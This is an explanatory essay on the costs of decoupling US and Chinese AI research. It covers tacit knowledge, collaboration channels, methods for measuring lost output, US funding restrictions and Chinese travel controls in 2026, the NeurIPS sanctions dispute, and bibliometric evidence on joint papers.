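# The costs of decoupling AI research between countries: progress, talent, replication and safety

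## What connects AI research across borders?

Decoupling AI research means reducing or cutting the connections through which researchers in different countries work together, move and exchange results. The field developed with these connections largely open. AI researchers publish with foreign colleagues, train in one country and take jobs in another, meet at international conferences and run each other's code. Since 2018 governments, above all those of the United States and China, have restricted many of these connections, mostly on grounds of national security, and in 2026 both countries tightened the limits further. Such restrictions could reduce research output, limit the movement of talent, make results harder to check and hinder work on AI safety. The size of these effects depends on what each connection provides and how easily researchers can replace it.

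Decoupling is a matter of degree. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, from a think tank that argues for engagement with China, describes a selective process in which the two countries separate in some fields and keep collaborating in others. Two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, writing for the Internet Governance Project in 2025, divide the broader term "technological decoupling" into falling collaboration, falling dependence on the other country's science and suppliers, and divergence, where the two countries' technologies develop separately. Research decoupling falls under the first and may or may not lead to the other two, since two countries can stop writing papers together and still depend on each other's ideas.

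Limits on trade, chips and investment are different from limits on collaboration. An export control on an advanced chip restricts what a laboratory can compute, and an investment ban restricts who may fund or own it, but neither stops its staff from writing a paper with somebody in Toronto. In practice, the effects of the two kinds of policy are hard to separate. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, observed that after the US chip controls of October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more weight on compressing AI models and running them cheaply. This change in research direction required no break between researchers. Simply comparing Chinese AI papers from before and after 2022 therefore mixes the effects of losing access to chips and losing collaborators.

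### Tacit knowledge

A connection between two laboratories can carry written results, labour, access to equipment, trust and tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge is the hardest of these to see, and the sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, defined it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Some of it is tricks of the trade that scientists keep to themselves or journals have no room for. Some is knowledge that experts do not realise they have. Sometimes two groups attend to different variables, so newcomers do not know what to ask and experts do not know what to explain.

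His case was a physics measurement. For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had claimed very high quality factors for sapphire, up to 4 × 10⁸. A higher quality factor means that a crystal's vibrations die away more slowly, which matters for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the claim, but nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. In the summer of 1998, the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow. The measurement succeeded only when he returned for another week in June 1999.

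He mostly taught the Glasgow group patience. He would keep varying the set-up by tiny amounts for days, when they would have accepted a repeated low reading as the answer. He also had habits that a published report would hardly record, such as hanging the crystal on a very short thread and pumping out the air for only half as long on trial runs. Collins (2001) adds, in his summary of the published version, that the thread was Chinese silk with pig grease on it. The Glasgow group trusted the Russian result within days of arriving in Moscow, many months before they could reproduce it, because they had watched careful people at work.

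An AI program, unlike a crystal, can be copied exactly and sent abroad. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that recreates the code behind machine-learning papers. It recovers details the papers omit in three ways: by reading the code of related papers, by running the program and seeing how it fails, and by inferring conventions from many implementations across a community. Using all three, the agent's versions came, on average, within about 10% of the performance of the official code on 40 recent papers. A good deal of the tacit knowledge in machine learning can therefore be recovered without researchers travelling. But the study defines tacit knowledge to include only omissions that an agent can repair from available papers, code and trial runs. That excludes an engineer's feel for which expensive training run to abandon on the third day,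 which is the kind of knowledge closest to the Glasgow case.

### The channels

Co-authors of a joint paper produce a written result, divide the work, sometimes share data or machines, and learn from each other. In some sciences, equipment is the main reason to collaborate. *Science Without Borders?* (Ganguli and MacGarvie, 2025), a survey of the economics of international science, reports that by 2010 almost half of the particle-physics papers by US authors had foreign co-authors, while most of those in nanotechnology and biotechnology came from purely American teams. Particle physicists need accelerators, which few places have. The closest equivalent in AI is a large computing cluster, which a team can use remotely if its owner and the law allow it. A researcher who loses a co-author can usually find another, but it is harder to find one who has the same skill and already shares the half-finished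 project.

Students and staff who move between countries do the most to connect AI research, because they bring both labour and tacit knowledge and continue to vouch for former colleagues. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a policy paper on AI competition, argues that non-disclosure agreements may protect specific information but cannot stop general methods and expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. People who never move abroad also benefit. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe a study of African scientists who trained in the United States under an AIDS research programme and then returned home. When one of them joined an institution, colleagues there who had no links to leading foreign institutions published substantially more. The study covers medical research, but the mechanism is not specific to medicine. These connections are slow to replace because training a new doctoral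 researcher takes years.

Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences because the field publishes many of its main results at meetings such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rather than in journals. The papers are also online, but attending lets researchers recruit, hear early about what failed, and meet people with whom they may start joint projects. Conferences also organise peer review among their own authors, which builds trust between strangers. A meeting can move online, as the International Congress of Mathematicians did in 2022 when Russia's invasion of Ukraine ruled out St Petersburg. *International Research Collaboration* (2018), a study of science as a whole, doubts that online contact can replace exchanging tacit knowledge face to face. Its argument relies on earlier literature and predates routine video calls, so it is better treated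 as a reason for caution than as a measurement.

Company laboratories abroad connect researchers through several channels within a single employer. Microsoft has run a laboratory in Beijing since 1998, and in 2015 its researchers there devised the residual network, a design that made very deep neural networks trainable and is now used worldwide. A foreign branch lets a company hire people who cannot or will not emigrate, and share code, computing time and unpublished results with them. If the branch closes, its staff will find other work locally, but this sharing has no obvious substitute because outsiders never had access to it.

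Shared code, data and open weights (a trained model's parameters, released for anyone to download, run and study) give recipients something that already works. They are easy to copy and almost impossible to recall once released. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in China and the United States engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. A user who loses access to one open model can often switch to another of similar ability. The weights do not include the know-how that produced them, and contact with the original team is still the quickest way to get it.

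Reading and citing published work is the easiest connection to maintain and the hardest to cut, because it depends only on work being published and requires nothing more from the author. It conveys little beyond written results, but it can continue when closer ties break. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found little sign of decoupling in citations between the two countries' AI patents, and the Quincy Institute notes that Chinese AI researchers still cite American work even as joint papers fall sharply.

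### One model's route

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. The model's route to American users began earlier, with the inputs to its development. Jin and colleagues show that Chinese developers make extensive use of US-origin open models, so a ban on releasing such models, or a decision by their makers to keep them private, would have restricted those inputs. Trade limits on hardware would have done so too, because R1 relied on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US rules.

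The second point was release. DeepSeek chose to publish, but its government could have forbidden it. The next was the download, which a hosting site can refuse and an importing country can outlaw. One US senator proposed roughly such a ban in 2025, in a bill to decouple American AI capabilities from China.

Employers can also restrict which foreign models researchers use. According to the Internet Governance Project, the University System of Georgia quickly put DeepSeek on its list of prohibited applications, citing data security. A rule against an app may not cover weights that a researcher runs on a university machine with no connection to China, but a cautious administrator may read it that way. Even if the researcher gets permission, the model may behave oddly in a new task, and the people who could explain why are in Hangzhou. Visa rules and rules on joint work then determine whether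 she can talk to them properly or has to find the cause by trial and error.

The last gate is commercial use. Researchers at US companies refer to Chinese models in their papers, but Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of them in US patents. They attribute this to legal review, compliance and caution about disclosure. That is plausible, but a company whose patents don't mention a Chinese model may be either avoiding it or using it without saying so. Only a few of these gates would stop the model weights, while several more would let the weights through but stop the help that comes with them.

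### Measuring a loss

The harm a restriction does to research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. A fall in joint papers is not necessarily a loss, because the researchers may be doing equally good work with other people. A rise in output does not rule out a loss either, since output might have risen more without the restriction.

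The most common way to estimate what would have happened without a restriction is difference-in-differences. It compares the change over time in a group the restriction affected with the change in a similar group it did not affect. The figures below, which are invented, show papers per researcher per year for two groups of AI researchers in the United States, before and after a restriction on work with China.

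| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with past co-authors in China | 5.0 | 5.2 | +0.2 |
| Researchers with past co-authors in Europe | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.8 |

If the China-linked group had followed the other group's path, it would have reached 6.0 papers a year, so the estimated loss is 0.8 papers a year, or about 13%, even though the group seems to have improved slightly when looked at alone. This estimate assumes that the two groups, even if they started at different levels, would have moved in parallel without the restriction. That can't be proved directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before. If the China-linked group had already been falling behind by 0.3 papers over each period of the same length, only 0.5 of the 0.8 could be attributed to the restriction.

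The restriction must also not affect the comparison group, a condition that is hard to meet when collaboration moves elsewhere. Ganguli and MacGarvie cite an estimate that the US share of China's joint work with foreign scientists fell by 15.4 percentage points from 2015 to 2022, and that other Western countries gained 10.2 of those points. If Chinese scientists turn to European partners, and the Americans who work with those Europeans also benefit, the restriction raises the second row of the table and the method overstates the loss.

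Jin and colleagues found that around major US policy events, weekly forks (copies of a code project that developers make to work on it) rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese language-model projects and by 0.012 for American ones, a difference of 0.131. Attributing this difference to the events requires assuming that forks would otherwise have grown in parallel for both groups. That assumption is questionable because the number of Chinese open models was growing fast in those years anyway, and Jin and colleagues rightly describe the result as an association.

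The measured effect of a restriction can also depend on when the study ends. After the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, American output in that field at first fell by 35–40%. A study ending in 2002 would have found only this drop, but according to Ganguli and MacGarvie, the gap faded after 2003, partly because US scientists joined foreign partners.

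### What the counts leave out

Nearly all such estimates use papers, patents and citations, because these are public and list names and addresses. If two teams cancel a project this year, the drop in publications may not appear for several years, which is why the Quincy Institute treats publication data as a lagging indicator. Nationality is also hard to assign. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) assigns a model to a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. Citations show that a work was acknowledged, but not whether it was used.

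The largest gap is unpublished industrial research. Of the 95 notable AI models from 2025 in that report, industry produced 87 and universities working alone produced one. The research group Epoch AI picked the models by hand, so the list doesn't represent all AI research, but it covers the work that governments worry about most. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* attributed the shift away from openness to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release, and reported that leading firms were asking staff to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

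Paper counts can also mislead about individual careers. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. Those who left universities permanently for industry went on to write 65% fewer papers a year, while their patenting rose several-fold. Judged by papers alone, many of them would appear to be in decline as scientists. If restrictions push foreign-born researchers out of American universities and into American companies, paper counts will overstate the loss to research, because part of the fall will reflect the change of employer. They will also miss any joint work between company teams that was never written up.

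## Which connections have been cut, and by whom?

Governments have restricted who may pay for joint AI papers, which institutions may take part and who may cross a border to work on them, but no general American or Chinese law forbids researchers in the two countries from writing one together. Some of these restrictions are legal prohibitions, while others are grant conditions that a researcher can escape by giving up the money. People also withdraw from entirely legal work because they fear how an official may judge it later.

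### The American presumption of openness

US policy starts from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued by the Reagan administration in 1985 and still in force. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and it keeps those results unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, the government classifies research when national security requires control and otherwise leaves it open.

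Export controls also exempt fundamental research. Without that exemption, they would affect any laboratory with foreign staff, because US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if it happens inside the United States (a "deemed export"). According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, the controls on dual-use technology don't apply to technology arising from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for security or proprietary reasons. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore help develop a new training method at an American university without a licence. If a corporate sponsor insists on keeping the method secret, the exemption lapses, and the university may need a licence, depending on the technology, the student's nationality and affiliation, and the intended use.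 The exemption covers little of what leading AI companies do, because they keep many of their methods secret.

It also doesn't entitle anyone to a grant, and most of the newer restrictions work through grants. In January 2021, in the last week of Donald Trump's first term, the presidential memorandum NSPM-33 made protecting federally funded research a government-wide aim. The Biden administration followed it with guidance that required universities to disclose more and to run research-security programmes. These rules mostly required researchers to disclose their foreign partners, while the 2026 measures forbid them from working with some of those partners.

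### Conditions on federal money

The oldest ban aimed at one country is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has attached to NASA's budget every year since 2011. It prohibits NASA from paying for bilateral work with the Chinese government or any Chinese-owned entity, even if the money never leaves the United States. Cooperation can go ahead if the FBI certifies it, according to *OMB Moves The Wolf Amendment Government-Wide* (Klein, 2026), an article on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. NASA funds only a small part of AI research, but the amendment has become a model for broader proposals.

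The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which support AI research mainly for medical uses, restrict work with every foreign country. Since 2003 they have required approval for any "foreign component", meaning a significant scientific part of a project that is done abroad. *Science agencies reportedly restricting international collaboration* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes NIH staff applying this rule more broadly in 2026. Staff flagged grantees' progress reports because a listed paper had a co-author at a foreign institution, apparently without checking where the work was done. One NIH institute reportedly asked research centres to promise that their authors would not work with the flagged co-authors again.

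Section 1286 of the defence act for 2019 directs the Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War, to list foreign institutions that it associates with problematic activity or with "malign" programmes for recruiting scientists. The defence act for 2025 bars the department from funding universities that conduct fundamental research with listed institutions, according to a record of research-security laws kept by the AAU, the association of leading American research universities. The ban therefore affects fundamental research, which NSDD-189 was meant to keep open. The Pentagon tightened its restrictions again in 2026, and the science agencies then moved to tighten theirs.

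For AI, the most important of these agencies is the National Science Foundation (NSF), because it pays for much of the computer science done in American universities. On 8 July 2026 it announced a policy that would stop its money from supporting work with organisations on any of 12 government lists. Ohio State University explains in *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* that the senior researchers on an award could not collaborate with listed organisations on the funded project. While the award lasted, they also could not hold a post at a listed organisation or accept research support from one. They and their university would have to certify compliance when they applied.

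Several of these lists were created for other purposes. The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, identifies foreign organisations to which American exporters may not sell certain goods without a licence. NSF would use it as a list of forbidden research partners. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, a *Science* article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, reported that the lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories and that the policy would rule out nearly all Chinese research institutions. These institutions include Nanjing University, the Beijing Institute of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China, according to Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won't Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026). The new policy drops NSF's earlier attempt to weigh the risks and benefits of such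 projects.

The policy's scope is less clear. Ohio State describes a ban on collaboration within NSF-funded projects, as does *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in which its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised the policy. On that reading, a professor with an NSF grant could still write an unrelated paper with a colleague in Nanjing, as long as no NSF money went into it. The University of Kentucky's guidance to staff is stricter and bars senior researchers from collaborating with listed entities or their employees for the duration of an award. An active laboratory usually has at least one grant running, so this version would exclude many American academics from such work altogether. The law firm Steptoe adds in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that the policy might apply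 to existing awards and even to buying standard research tools from a listed company.

It is also unclear whether the policy has taken effect. As of early December 2026, NSF has announced the ban and universities are preparing for it, but there is no clear public confirmation of when it took effect. NSF intended to implement it on 1 October 2026, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*. Kentucky still called it anticipated in a reminder sent some time after 4 August. GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference* reports that NSF's head of research security spoke of implementing it "next year", which could mean 2027 or the fiscal year that began in October. The University of South Alabama tells staff on its *Research Security* page that full implementation falls in fiscal year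 2027 but that NSF has already begun to incorporate the restrictions.

The White House budget office proposed a still broader change on 29 May 2026. Its draft rule would rewrite the terms of almost all federal grants, give political appointees more say over who receives them and make them easier to cancel. Klein reports that it would also ban the use of grant money with certain "covered" countries and require approval for research by foreign entities, which would extend something like the Wolf Amendment to every agency. In September, Congress passed a temporary funding law that barred the office from finalising the rule through 11 December, so the rule was not in force at the start of December. But more than 100 organisations, including the main university associations, have complained to Congress that other agencies are copying it, and Inside Higher Ed reports that their letter names NSF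 as one of those agencies. It is not clear whether the agencies' versions include the limits on foreign work.

An administration can withdraw a policy of this kind as easily as it announced it. A statute would last longer. In May 2026, Moolenaar introduced a bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, that would prohibit certain federally funded collaborations with foreign entities. The House referred it to its science committee. Congress did not adopt an earlier, more intrusive amendment to the 2026 defence act, which would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign entities.

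As a result, whether a joint project is legal depends largely on who pays the American partner. Suppose a professor in Ohio wants to write an AI paper with a colleague at the University of Science and Technology of China, and both intend to publish everything.

| Who funds the American's part | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The university, from its own money | Allowed, if the work stays within the fundamental-research exemption |
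| NIH | Needs approval if a significant part takes place in China, and possibly for the co-authorship alone |
| NASA | Prohibited as bilateral work, unless the FBI certifies it |
| Department of Defense | Prohibited if the partner is on the Section 1286 list |
| NSF | Prohibited under the announced policy, whose start date is uncertain |

Canada's scheme is narrower. Since 2024 its federal research funders have refused to fund projects that advance a listed sensitive technology, including AI, if any researcher on the project is affiliated with or receives support from a named foreign institution with military or security links. A Canadian working on a subject outside the list can therefore keep a partner whom NSF would rule out. Britain screens individuals through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects to obtain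 a certificate before they apply for a visa. The scheme exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allied countries.

### Investigations and visas

From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions meant to counter economic espionage. According to The Wire China, a news magazine, it ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. In the same years, NIH officials questioned universities about grantees who had not disclosed foreign posts or funding. Both campaigns enforced existing rules, often disclosure rules that universities had treated as paperwork, and neither made it illegal to work with China. But a researcher's long-standing Chinese affiliation could now be used as evidence against them.

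Visa limits, by contrast, completely bar the people they cover. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its strategy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt, but the restrictions depend on where an applicant has studied or worked, so a graduate student can be barred because of the university they attended as an undergraduate. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), described the restrictions as still in place in October 2026.

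### Chinese controls

China's restrictions mostly concern who may leave the country. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Later press reports said that some prominent researchers needed approval to travel. Officials give these instructions to individuals and their employers, so outsiders cannot tell how many people they apply to or what happens to those who ignore them.

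The formal rules are narrower. InfoCom reports that Beijing can now impose exit bans lasting months or years on Chinese citizens who violate export controls in a way that threatens the country's industrial or technological security. Publishing an ordinary paper would not normally be such a violation, but taking unpublished know-how to a foreign employer might be. Officials have also reportedly used exit bans during commercial reviews. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*, says the authorities had reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving while regulators examined Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company.

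Chinese institutions also respond to foreign limits, and their responses can cut further connections. The reaction to NSF's July 2026 announcement was mostly verbal. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), an article in the state science newspaper Science and Technology Daily, put the phrase "research security policy" in quotation marks and argued that the policy would damage joint work. A dispute over a conference four months earlier had brought much stronger action.

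### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

The California-based foundation that runs NeurIPS has to obey US sanctions wherever the conference meets. On 23 March 2026 it published the handbook for that year's conference, due to open in Sydney in December. Caixin, in *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), reported that the handbook was the first to tie submissions explicitly to sanctions. The foundation wrote that it could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations.

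The wording of the NeurIPS sanctions policy did not match the link beside it. The original clause, which the state-run newspaper Global Times quoted in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*, referred to the list of Specially Designated Nationals, the people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. It extended the ban to anyone NeurIPS reasonably believed to represent or be affiliated with somebody on that list. The link led to a US Treasury search tool that also covers other sanctions lists. One of these names Chinese companies whose securities Americans may not trade, but that restriction does not prevent anyone from reviewing the companies' papers. An author who found an employer on that list could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the conference was closed to it.

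On that reading, the excluded companies included Huawei, which had previously sponsored NeurIPS, the chipmaker SMIC, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China understood the rule to cover their collaborators too, so a student at an unlisted university could have lost a paper because one co-author worked at Huawei. The conference also had a lot to lose, because in 2025 China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers presented there, according to the website AI World, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

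The China Computer Federation reacted first. On 25 March it asked Chinese researchers not to review for NeurIPS or submit papers to it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use when they judge publications. The Chinese Association of Automation called for a boycott the next day. Some Chinese researchers declined invitations to help run the review process. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no link to any listed institution, also refused to review, The Transmitter reported in *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

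On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, went beyond appeals and announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications to fund travel to NeurIPS 2026. It would spend the money on domestic conferences or on foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for CAST's own projects. The measure was narrower than some news reports implied, because it did not prohibit anyone from submitting, and CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese scientific society had evaluated it.

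NeurIPS reversed course the same day, four days after it had published the handbook. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said the link had led to a tool covering far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to follow. It took responsibility for the error, which it blamed on a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and said it had not intended to go beyond its obligations. It also described the corrected policy as consistent with its own past practice and with that of ACM and IEEE, the computing and engineering societies. By early April, the handbook's section on institutional eligibility had shrunk to a single line referring readers to US State Department guidelines, and that line was still there in late November.

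That removed the mistaken ban, but the conference still excludes organisations with which US law prohibits dealings. How far the law requires a conference to go is debatable. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling under which journals would have needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, so IEEE's journals could go on reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born researcher at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the organisers should have made clear whether they had asked for exemptions. Others suggested moving the foundation out of the United States. Chinese researchers had a precedent for a successful protest. In 2019 IEEE backed down from restrictions on Huawei researchers, as AFP recalled in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

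The China Computer Federation accepted the explanation, according to a *Nature* report relayed by Dagens in *China boycotts US AI conference*, but CAST kept its measures. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior organiser of peer review) told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit, in case colleagues or officials judged it "politically incorrect" and it hurt their careers. He added that national scientific bodies had approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences, including his own, about making those conferences more competitive. If the conferences succeed, they will draw papers away from NeurIPS long after this dispute ends.

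The number of researchers who stayed away is unknown, because there is no count of the 2026 papers by country to compare with the previous year's. But the withdrawal was not complete. On 2 December, 网易 (NetEase) announced in *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) that Liu Tieyan would be the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute. Researchers from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group also stayed on the organising committee. An invitation to one eminent scientist is weak evidence of what doctoral students chose, because they depend more on official approval.

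The China Computer Federation had downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in its rankings, but Chinese researchers did not submit fewer papers to it in 2026, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone). They submitted more than any other group, and visa problems then kept many of them from attending. This suggests that visa problems may limit Chinese participation more than an association's disapproval does. The comparison with NeurIPS is only partial, because a lower ranking is a milder signal than a boycott over national dignity. Submissions to NeurIPS could still have fallen.

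### Bans and chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something the law allows because they fear the consequences. It looks the same as a ban in publication data, because a joint paper is missing whether a rule prevented it or its authors abandoned it out of caution. The two need different remedies, since a government can repeal a ban but cannot order nervous researchers to work with colleagues in China.

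University administrators have good reason to be more cautious than the law requires, because approving a forbidden collaboration may lose the university its grants, and blocking a lawful one rarely causes them trouble. This has happened with the Wolf Amendment, which for years did not apply to Chinese nationals who were not officially representing their government. Rock-Torcivia reports that in 2026 NASA told some grantees that papers with co-authors in China might break the rule, and that the grantees might be sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Northwestern University now advises its NASA-funded researchers that anyone with connections to a Chinese institution, whatever their nationality, is prohibited from taking part. NSF's policy is having a similar effect before it is clearly in force, because universities such as Rochester have already told researchers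 to review their planned collaborations.

Some individual researchers are also wary of contact with Chinese colleagues. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China, as a personal observation, that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a large public university, who asked not to be named, said he is very careful in his dealings with Chinese colleagues even though his work is in the public domain. These are the impressions of a few people. In a 2023 survey of scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 65% were worried about collaborations with China. Rock-Torcivia, who cites the survey, does not describe the respondents, and the figure does not show how many of them dropped a project.

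Their caution is reasonable, because a published paper is a permanent record. In February 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who had allegedly worked on NASA-funded research with a Chinese colleague. According to Mondaq's analysis, the letters also included a count of his papers going back to 2013. Of about 58 that acknowledged support from the Department of Energy, 31 involved a Chinese research centre that is now on the Entity List. A researcher deciding on a joint project today has to guess which institutions will be on a list in ten years, and who will be examining the researcher's past papers.

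Clearer rules would reduce this fear more than milder but vague ones. When R&D World asked NASA about the warnings, the agency said it had not reinterpreted the Wolf Amendment or issued new guidance. A grantee writing a paper with a co-author in Hefei would still not know whether to submit it.

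## How far have US and Chinese AI research come apart?

China is still the most frequent foreign partner of American AI researchers. But researchers in the two countries write fewer papers together than the amount of research each country produces would suggest, and this gap was widening long before the restrictions that began in 2018. The trend since about 2019 is less clear, with some measurements showing joint work falling and others showing it growing slowly or hardly changing. Much of the disagreement arises because research teams counted different things.

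### More joint papers and a wider gap

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, studied nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. For each year, they measured the link between each pair of countries by the number of papers their researchers wrote together. The link between the United States and China was the strongest from 2008 on, and it kept growing.

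Large countries would have many joint papers even if researchers chose foreign partners at random, so a raw count is a poor measure of how close two countries are. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and only 52 with Tunisians, but those 52 made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations, while the 198 made up about 5% of Italy's.

To allow for size, Gallo and colleagues compared the real network with a null model, a randomised version of it. They generated 500 random networks for each year. In these networks every country has, on average, as many partner countries and as many joint papers as it had in reality, but chance decides who works with whom. The average number of joint papers for a pair of countries across the 500 networks is the expected number. A z-score then measures how far the actual number is from the expected one, in standard deviations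 (a measure of how widely the random results vary):

z = (actual number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation

The US–China collaboration score was negative, meaning that the two countries worked together less than chance would predict, and it fell further between 2000 and 2021. A score above 2 would mean that they worked together clearly more than chance.

A simpler null model shows how joint work can grow while the score falls. Suppose each country's total number of papers with foreign co-authors is fixed, each paper joins only two countries, and countries are otherwise paired at random. The expected number of US–China papers is then roughly the American total times the Chinese total, divided by the sum of all countries' totals. The figures below are invented.

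| Invented example | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| US papers with foreign co-authors | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chinese papers with foreign co-authors | 200 | 2,400 |
| All countries' totals added together | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Expected US–China papers | 50 | 450 |
| Actual US–China papers | 45 | 300 |
| Actual as a percentage of expected | 90% | 67% |
| US–China papers as a share of US joint papers | 4.5% | 10% |
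| US–China papers as a share of Chinese joint papers | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Joint papers rise almost sevenfold, but the expected number rises ninefold. If the standard deviation is 10 in the earlier year and 50 in the later one, the z-score falls from −0.5 to −3, even if no collaboration ends. The shares also depend on whose papers are in the denominator. An official looking at American joint work would find that China's share had more than doubled, while one looking at Chinese joint work would find that the American share had nearly halved.

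A z-score depends on the spread of the random networks as well as on the gap, so it doesn't measure how many papers are missing. In the example, the score becomes six times as negative while the shortfall grows from 10% to 33%.

The null model also ignores distance and language, so some shortfall in collaboration between the US and China is unsurprising. Distance might explain part of why it has grown. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, analysed 39 million papers from all fields of science between 2000 and 2022 and found that distance had become a greater obstacle to international collaboration. But after they allowed for distance and for how much each city publishes, the tendency of American and Chinese researchers to work together was still close to zero, and it had declined further since 2015.

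### The years since 2019

The AI papers in the null-model study end in 2021, before the American chip controls and well before the restrictions of 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the record to 2025 with 1.4 million publications from Web of Science, a commercial citation database. They divide AI collaboration into four phases: a network led by the West until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, peak collaboration under growing political strain from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" since 2022, with the world's collaborations forming one cluster around China and another around the United States. China publishes more, but in their analysis the United States keeps more structural influence in the network. The phase names reflect both the shape of the network and political events, so the boundary at 2022 is partly a matter of interpretation.

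Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that the AI partnership between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that the joint share of publications has been declining. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence and security think tank, found the same peak year across more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, including AI. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies involved American scientists. The latest figure is slightly more than one in four, though the United States is still China's largest partner.

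The number of US–China papers in AI alone kept rising for at least two more years. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted about 3% more of them in 2021 than in 2020, while Japanese government analysts found that joint papers across all fields had fallen by 5%. This need not contradict Zhang's peak in 2019. The Wire China does not specify whether the peak was in the number of joint papers or in their share, and 3% growth in a field that is growing much faster means a falling share. ETO also points out that the databases differ.

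ASPI adjusts for size by calculating "collaboration intensity", which is joint work divided by the geometric mean of the two countries' research output (the square root of their product). On this measure, US–China collaboration is drifting back to its 2005 level. Collaboration intensity is not interchangeable with a z-score. When two countries come to dominate a field, chance alone would pair them more often, but ASPI's formula ignores the rest of the world and so does not subtract that effect. If the totals in the invented example were each country's output, the intensity would rise slightly, from 0.10 to 0.11, even though joint papers fell from 90% to 67% of the expected number.

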